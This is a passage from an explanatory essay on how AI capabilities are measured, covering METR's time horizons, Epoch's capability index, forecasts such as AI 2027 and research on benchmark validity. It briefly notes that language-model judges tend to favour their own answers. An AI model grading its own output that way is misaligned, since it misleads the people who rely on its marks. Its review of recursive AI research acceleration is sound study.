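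Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some of the new tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Weaker performance on such tasks is not surprising, because reinforcement learning is much easier to apply when a program can check the answer. A horizon of a working week now appears alongside tasks for which no length of time is a good description of what the models lack.

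The same article also states that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the 2025 paper reported a doubling every seven months for the whole period since 2019. The four-month figure applies to shorter, more recent periods.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI took a different approach. Anson Ho and colleagues described it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, uses it to compare models over time. Instead of timing people, Epoch infers the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model together, from a large table of published scores. The method comes from *item response theory*, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its usual form,

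expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer looks for the values that best reproduce all the scores at once.

Suppose that α is 0.1 for two benchmarks, one of difficulty 130 and the other of difficulty 160. A model that scores 88% on the easier benchmark and 27% on the harder one has a capability of 150. A later model takes only the harder benchmark and scores 50%, which gives it a capability of 160. Its expected score on the easier benchmark is 95%. As with chess players who have never played each other, two models can be compared as long as a chain of shared tests connects them. This lets Epoch continue a single trend line when old benchmarks saturate and harder ones replace them.

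ECI units have no meaning outside the index. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's anchor makes its numbers easier to interpret, and that doing without one lets Epoch combine many more benchmarks. A gain of ten ECI points means a model has improved, but readers can't tell from the number alone what it can now do.

A single score also can't show how models differ between subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra the highest ECI, 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Astra scores a record 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but on software engineering benchmarks it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. A different mix of benchmarks could therefore have put Fable 5.1 first.

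Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models for people choosing between them, uses a weighted average of benchmark scores for its Intelligence Index. In November 2026 it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65. An average is easier to check than a fitted curve, since anyone with the scores and weights can recalculate it. But every model needs a score on every test, and replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers all the results, so old and new scores can't be compared directly.

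The two kinds of index also treat progress near the top of a test differently. In an equally weighted average, a rise from 96% to 98% on one benchmark counts the same as a rise from 46% to 48% on another. On a curve like Epoch's, if α is the same for both benchmarks, the first rise implies nine times as much added capability. This is partly reasonable because halving the last few errors is often hard. But those errors may also be faults in the answer key, as they were for many ImageNet photographs.

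### Has progress sped up?

An index used only to rank models has to put them in the right order. A claim that progress has accelerated also requires each point on the index to represent the same increase in capability, because it compares the points gained in different years. Company safety documents now include such claims.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company promises at each level of risk, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches it when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In its filing to sell shares, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

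METR examined the question with access to Anthropic's internal information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Part of the evidence was that Anthropic's pace of progress on the ECI had roughly doubled since October 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

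Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that, to avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

Google DeepMind used an internal index to support its conclusion that AI was not yet building itself at the company. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

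Google's explanation may be right, but a single point above the trend line can also be the start of an acceleration. In METR's first chart, o3 was such a point, and the faster trend was real. A month later, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, as saying that using AI to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two laboratories may also differ, with steady progress at Google and faster progress at Anthropic.

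Both arguments depend on which benchmarks are in the index. In its own study of whether capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have focused on training their models in these subjects, where answers are easy to check, so Epoch warned that the speed-up might not extend to other work. An index made mostly of programming and mathematics benchmarks will rise faster when companies concentrate on those subjects, even if models improve at nothing else.

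### Forecasting with the line

The best-known forecast to use the time horizon is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a month after METR's chart. In it, AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The scenario assumes that the horizon's growth will speed up, which greatly affects the predicted date. If one doubling takes four months and each later one takes 15% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4 / 0.15, or about 27 months, after which the horizon is infinite. METR replies to suggestions of this kind that an ordinary exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time.

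Readers began checking the scenario within months. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. A commenter replied that the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year, and took the gap as strong evidence against the scenario. The commenter was right that the curve was too high for 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours, so by the usual ratio its 80% horizon was about one hour. By autumn 2026, however, Mowshowitz judged that the speed-up of research at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario.

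Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the *AI 2027* team called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", and that people endlessly shared screenshots of the chart. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped start the campaign for a slowdown in AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. They also cite a comparison with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide that supported the case for climate policy. Unlike carbon dioxide, which is a physical quantity, a time horizon is a statistical estimate that changes when METR changes the tasks.

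Economists and investors extend the trend in task time horizons further. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the software business, extends it to 2,000 hours, or one working year. Like METR, it excludes models with horizons above 16 hours, so 2,000 hours is at least 125 times the longest horizon used to fit the trend. The paper calls this an extrapolation and says the dates are not a forecast of when AI will replace software products.

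The most direct challenge comes from Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam converted ECI scores into METR-style horizons and compared them with data OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own research. For the same models, the converted 80% horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. For the best model of September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI's figure must be about 12 minutes.

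Some of the gap probably comes from the conversion, since METR did not measure those horizons itself. Some may also come from whose working time was used to measure task length. If the laboratories used the time their own experienced staff would need, METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers suggests that this alone could account for a factor of five to 18. That still leaves a difference of two to eight times, which fits what METR found about messy work. Naam's claim that the internal horizons are also growing much more slowly is more serious, because critics of METR's levels have mostly not disputed its growth rate. For OpenAI, the claim rests on the change from June to October, which is a short period for measuring a trend.

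Forecasters who relied on the horizon have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra made predictions for the year, partly from METR's figures. A few weeks later, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her software engineering predictions already felt "much too conservative". Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, was mid-2029, but they said it might arrive in 2027 if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued. That trend has continued so far. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from 40 hours in November 2026, it will reach 167 hours in mid-2027.

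The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, made the largest errors, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

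Mathematics is one of the subjects AI companies have trained their models hardest on, so a forecaster could badly underestimate scores on FrontierMath and still be right about work that nobody can mark automatically. Todd's other example, revenue, is harder to dismiss because customers do not pay for test scores, though they may pay for abilities that fall well short of replacing a researcher. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July.

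## Do these measures still measure anything?

People who object to AI benchmarks often treat three claims as one: that somebody chose the measure, that the choice was arbitrary, and that the measure is wrong. The first is true of every measure. A choice is arbitrary if the people who made it had no better reason for it than for some alternative, and a measure is wrong if it leads its users to false conclusions. The middle of the chess rating scale was set arbitrarily, since 5000 would have worked as well as 2000, yet ratings still predict who wins. The ImageNet organisers had a good reason to allow five guesses, but the resulting score misled people about how machines compare with humans.

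The three claims also need different evidence. A historian can show that people chose a measure. Showing that the choice mattered requires recalculating the results with a different measure. Showing that a measure is wrong requires evidence other than the measure's own results.

### Twelve institutions

Koch, Denton and colleagues' *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021) counted how often machine learning papers used each data set, using records from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of papers and results. More than half of the 43,140 uses were of data sets from twelve institutions, most of them Western.

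They measured concentration with the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use for inequality of income. For n data sets, with xᵢ uses of data set i and an average of x̄ uses, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

They multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. A value of 0 means papers use all the data sets equally, and 1 means they all use the same one. If papers use five data sets 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 times, the corrected coefficient is 0.60, which was also the median across research tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task's literature, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 since 2015, though the trend was weaker for language tasks.

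In the median computer vision task, 72% of papers used data sets made for a different task. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images used data made for that purpose. Researchers kept creating new data sets for their own tasks, but fewer papers used them.

Some concentration is healthy, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge, because researchers can compare two systems only on a shared test. But the few institutions that supply the tests also influence what everyone else works on. In face recognition, companies, the US military or the Chinese government provided all the funding for four of the eight leading data sets. Microsoft withdrew one of the four after a dispute about privacy.

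Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that benchmarks also narrowed the range of methods, though this is harder to establish. They interviewed 45 people from across the history of the field and searched about 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 for keywords from five approaches to AI. The number of papers on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, rose sharply from 2013. The number on rival approaches stayed flat while the field grew, so their share shrank.

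They attribute this to career incentives. If a paper needs a record score to count as important, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the current record-holder. Researchers also used to publish *learning curves*, which plot a program's accuracy against the number of training examples. Tables of accuracy alone largely replaced them, so a method that needed a million examples no longer looked worse than one that needed a thousand.

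Another, simpler explanation for the flat lines is that the other methods did not work as well. Koch and Peterson themselves credit benchmarks with much of the field's progress. In DARPA's first speech contest, in 1987, a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon. A year later, with five more teams taking part, the statistical approach won decisively, after years of argument had failed to settle which approach was better. To find out whether the field later abandoned a good method, someone would have to invest as much money and talent in it as companies have invested in neural networks.

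### Seventy ways to pick four tasks

It is much easier to test whether a different choice of tasks would have produced a different winner. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) took the scores of about 55 models on the eight language tasks of SuperGLUE and recalculated the ranking for every possible selection of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

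If the winner for each selection of four tasks had been drawn at random from the 55 models, about 40 models would have come first at least once. Only six did, so the other 49 could not have won whichever four tasks the organisers had picked. The tests did separate good models from poor ones, but the order of the top three varied almost as much as it would have by chance.

The models were also unusually alike, mostly Transformers with small design changes. Many of their scores were therefore probably close, and a slightly different way of averaging could easily reverse their order. The result is strong evidence against treating a narrow first place as proof of a better method, but it is less informative about comparisons between models that are years apart.

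Dehghani and colleagues call this a lottery because a method has to suit the tests that happen to be popular when it appears. Averaging scores over many tasks also favours all-rounders, since one very bad result can ruin the average of a model that is excellent at everything else, even if its users never need the task it failed. In fields with no agreed tests, such as recommender systems, researchers choose their own and can pick ones that suit their method, perhaps without meaning to.

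### The museum of everything

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues compare benchmarks that claim to measure general abilities, such as understanding language, to a museum in a 1974 children's book. The museum, which the Muppet Grover visits, claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, and its last door, marked "Everything Else", opens onto the street. Raji, Bender and colleagues argue that no test can represent an ability in general, because every test has particular contents from a particular time and place.

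GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, is one of their main examples. Its makers asked colleagues informally for ideas and got 30 proposals. They dropped some because of licences or awkward formats, and others because models already did too well on them. The remaining tasks all required a judgement about one English sentence or a pair of them. ImageNet has similar limits. An analysis of its pictures found that 45% came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India.

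Every measurement is finite, so a test's finite size cannot be the whole problem. A pollster can estimate how 40 million people will vote from a thousand interviews because the pollster has something close to a list of voters and can pick names from it at random. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that require understanding language, so GLUE's tasks are not a random sample of them. Adding more tasks would not make the sample random, which is why Raji and colleagues do not see it as a solution.

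The same score can mean different things on different tasks. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff pointed out that 80% accuracy might be enough for sorting irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. An average over the two tasks doesn't show this difference.

These criticisms concern what people conclude from a benchmark. Raji and colleagues object to statements like Microsoft's in January 2021 that its DeBERTa model's score on SuperGLUE "marks an important milestone toward general AI". They do not deny that benchmarks are useful for specific, well-defined tasks, but for broader questions they recommend other methods, such as audits, analysis of a system's errors, and test cases designed systematically to cover a problem.

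### Why the order survives

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts the case against benchmarks but thinks it is incomplete. The textbook rule was to lock test data away, but researchers put it on the internet and reused it for years, which should have ruined it. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and asks why they worked.

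Part of his answer is that a benchmark can rank programs reliably even when its scores are unreliable. Every program scored lower on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet photographs, but the order hardly changed. In a more extreme test, Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web pictures that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible, and trained six well-known network designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with similar gains from one to the next.

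Rankings change less than scores do, because much of what changes a score affects every model. If the new photographs are blurrier, a program that scored 80% may drop to 68%, and another may drop from 75% to 63%. The old scores are then useless as predictions, but the first program still leads by five points.

Giving both models the same questions also removes much of the luck from the comparison. Suppose two models answer 10,000 questions. Only the first is right on 300, only the second is right on 200, and on the rest they are both right or both wrong. The first leads by one percentage point, with a standard error of √500 / 10,000, or 0.22 points. If each had answered a separate set of 10,000 questions and scored around 80%, the standard error would have been 0.57 points, and a one-point lead could plausibly have been chance.

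Standard statistical bounds do not explain why years of reusing the same test photographs did so little harm. If researchers fix 10,000 programs in advance and test them on 50,000 photographs, one such bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, that every program will score within about 1.1 percentage points of its true accuracy. If researchers can adjust each new program in response to every earlier score, the guaranteed margin widens to roughly 45 points, which is too wide to be useful.

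In 2015 Avrim Blum and Hardt showed that a leaderboard can do far better if it reveals a score only when it clearly beats the record. Researchers then learn nothing from most attempts except that they failed. With 30 new records, each rounded to a whole point, the bound for the same 10,000 programs is about 6.5 points. Real researchers also saw the scores of their failures, but they mostly copied the winners, which may have had a similar effect. The reason is still unclear, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*.

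### Conditions that language models break

The ImageNet programs mostly trained on the same pictures and attempted the same single task, and people supplied the labels. None of this holds for current language models, and Hardt thinks this makes their rankings less trustworthy.

Companies train language models on enormous amounts of web text, which may include practice material for a test or the test itself. A weaker model can then beat a stronger one because its training included more of this material. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task just before the test, so that all are equally well prepared. This works for finding the model with the most potential, but someone who wants to use a model without further training may reasonably prefer the one that is already prepared.

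Combining many tasks causes a different problem, which voting theorists have long studied. Suppose a benchmark ranks models on three tasks and averages the ranks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on one, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Now the benchmark adds two weak models, C and D.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
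| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed and neither newcomer is a serious contender. Averaging the scores instead of the ranks avoids this, but the result then depends on how far apart the scores on each task are. Hardt reports an unavoidable trade-off in which more varied tasks make the combined ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

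The last condition is reliable marking. As models overtake the people who used to check their answers, developers increasingly use other models as judges, which tend to favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this bias using a small number of answers marked by people. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling that number would, so developers still need expensive human marking.

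### One ability or many

If scores on all tests mostly reflected one underlying ability, the choice of tests would matter much less. David Ilić looked for such an ability in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023). He applied factor analysis, the method behind Spearman's *g*, to the scores of 1,232 models on a public leaderboard for freely available models and 88 models on GLUE. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variation. In 2024 Ilić and Gilles Gignac again found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, although they asked in their title whether it indicated general intelligence or "achievement".

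So a model that does well on one of these tests will probably do well on the others. The cause is less clear. The scores may rise together because the models in these studies ranged from small to very large, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies rise together because both increase with age. In Ilić's first study, the factor had a correlation of 0.49 with model size, so size could account for about a quarter of the variation in the factor. The amount and quality of training text probably account for more.

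The models were not independent either, because many entries on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals, such as Meta's LLaMA, and most of the originals were trained on similar collections of web text. A thousand models from a handful of families therefore provide much less evidence than a thousand people.

The choice of tests also matters. These were written questions, mostly in English and often multiple-choice. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on a more varied set of 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and core language modelling. Vision tests might well add another, since leading models still do badly at some visual questions that people find easy.

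A strong general factor can appear without a general ability, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 in reply to Spearman. Suppose a mind, or a model, has 1,000 small, unrelated skills, and each test draws on 800 of them at random. Any two tests then share about 640 skills, and their scores correlate at 640/800, or 0.8. Four such tests would produce a single factor that accounts for 85% of the variation, the same share that Ilić found.

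For someone choosing a model, it may not matter why scores on different tests correlate. The correlation makes a broad index a fair guide to tests outside it, provided that those tests resemble the ones in the index and nobody has trained the model specifically for the index. But it makes it harder to show that a test of legal reasoning, for example, measures legal reasoning. If scores on that test closely follow scores on other tests, it may only be measuring how good the model is overall.

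### Proofs that were in no answer key

The best evidence that scores rise together because models have become better at more than tests comes from results that no test-maker could have supplied. Models now solve most of FrontierMath, but its problems have known answers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified the proof as correct. Earlier that month the computer scientist Scott Aaronson announced, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, that an AI system had settled a long-open question in quantum computing that bears his name.

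Nobody had these answers, so no model could have been trained on them. The high scores in mathematics therefore reflected an ability that extends well beyond the tests, and it was wrong to dismiss them as memorised.

The proofs are weaker evidence about work that a computer cannot check, such as designing AI evaluations, which models failed to do in METR's test. Alpöge also guided the early part of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Companies are much more likely to announce the problems their systems solve than the ones they don't, so a list of successes doesn't show how often the systems succeed.

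Famous mathematical problems can become benchmarks too. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to companies using such problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and the other signatories accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solutions had only ever been a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want.

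### From a score to a conclusion

Psychologists have a method for deciding what a test score can support, called *validity theory*. In the version that Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt for machine learning, validity does not belong to the test. It belongs to a conclusion that somebody draws from the test. They write this as

M ∧ A → I

where M is the measurement, A is a set of further assumptions, and I is the inference. The score alone implies very little, and each bolder conclusion needs more assumptions and more evidence for them. They describe five kinds of inference.

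| Inference | What somebody concludes from the score | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model will do about as well on new questions of the same kind | The model is independent of the test questions, which are a random sample and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It will do about as well on other tests of the same task | Results hold up with other data and other scoring rules |
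| Conceptualisation | It is this good at the task itself, such as recognising what is in a picture | The questions, data and scoring rule represent the task properly |
| Predictability | Nobody could do better than the best score | Entrants tried varied methods with enough data, and the data include everything relevant |
| Decision | People should use the model for a given purpose | The decision rule reflects real costs and benefits, is fair between groups and has no harmful side effects |

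Freiesleben and Zezulka first apply the scheme to ImageNet. The claim that a program with 5% error on ImageNet also has 5% error on pictures in general fails at extrapolation, because scores drop sharply on even slightly different pictures. The claim that a program with a better ImageNet score is usually better at classifying pictures holds, because rankings carry over to many other collections. This second claim is enough to justify using ImageNet to track progress, but not a headline about machines seeing better than people.

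Their other case reverses this pattern. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for American 15-year-olds, including their school grades and whether their household had suffered material hardship. The data came from surveys of more than 4,200 families, starting at the children's birth. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for hardship and 0.19 for grades. The ranking of the teams was unreliable. When researchers resampled the test families, the winner for grades changed more than half the time. But the low level of the scores was reliable, since every entry did badly.

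The data contained about 13,000 facts per family but covered only a few thousand families, too few to learn from reliably. When researchers interviewed 40 of the families, they found important things the surveys had missed. For example, one girl who got better grades than predicted had strong support from people outside her immediate family. Another study predicted the hourly wages of people in their forties much better, with a score of 0.53. Some people concluded that lives are inherently unpredictable, but this evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude more narrowly that, with the data usually available, predictions about individual lives will probably be poor, especially for young people from marginalised groups.

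Claims that a language model can reason, or has a sense of morality, need still more support. They require a theory of what the ability is and how it appears in answers, and evidence that a test's results agree with those of other tests of the same ability and differ from those of tests of other abilities. Psychologists have worked on such theories of human thinking for decades without settling them, and nobody knows how far they apply to machines.

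A model may not have a stable trait for a test to measure. Johnson (2026) reports in her doctoral thesis, *Measuring the Machine*, that in 2022 small changes in the wording of a question about the importance of family drew quite different answers from Google's LaMDA model. She proposes recording the spread of a model's answers across many wordings instead of a single verdict. This suits questions about values better than arithmetic, where one answer is right whatever the wording.

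### Counting the definitions

Few benchmark makers do all this work. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies that criticise benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later, and sorted the complaints into nine groups, from poor documentation to gaming of results. The reviewers work for the European Commission, whose AI law relies on benchmarks in several places. They deliberately collected criticism, so their review shows what can go wrong but not how often.

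For their 2025 paper *Measuring What Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of the ability they were supposed to measure, but the experts classed nearly half of those definitions as contested. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty for comparing models.

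A measure can be useful even when people disagree about how to define what it measures. Regnault worked out which thermometers to trust without an agreed definition of temperature. The missing statistics are harder to excuse. Benchmark developers can estimate how much a score would change with another sample of questions before anyone agrees on what reasoning is, but most had not reported this.
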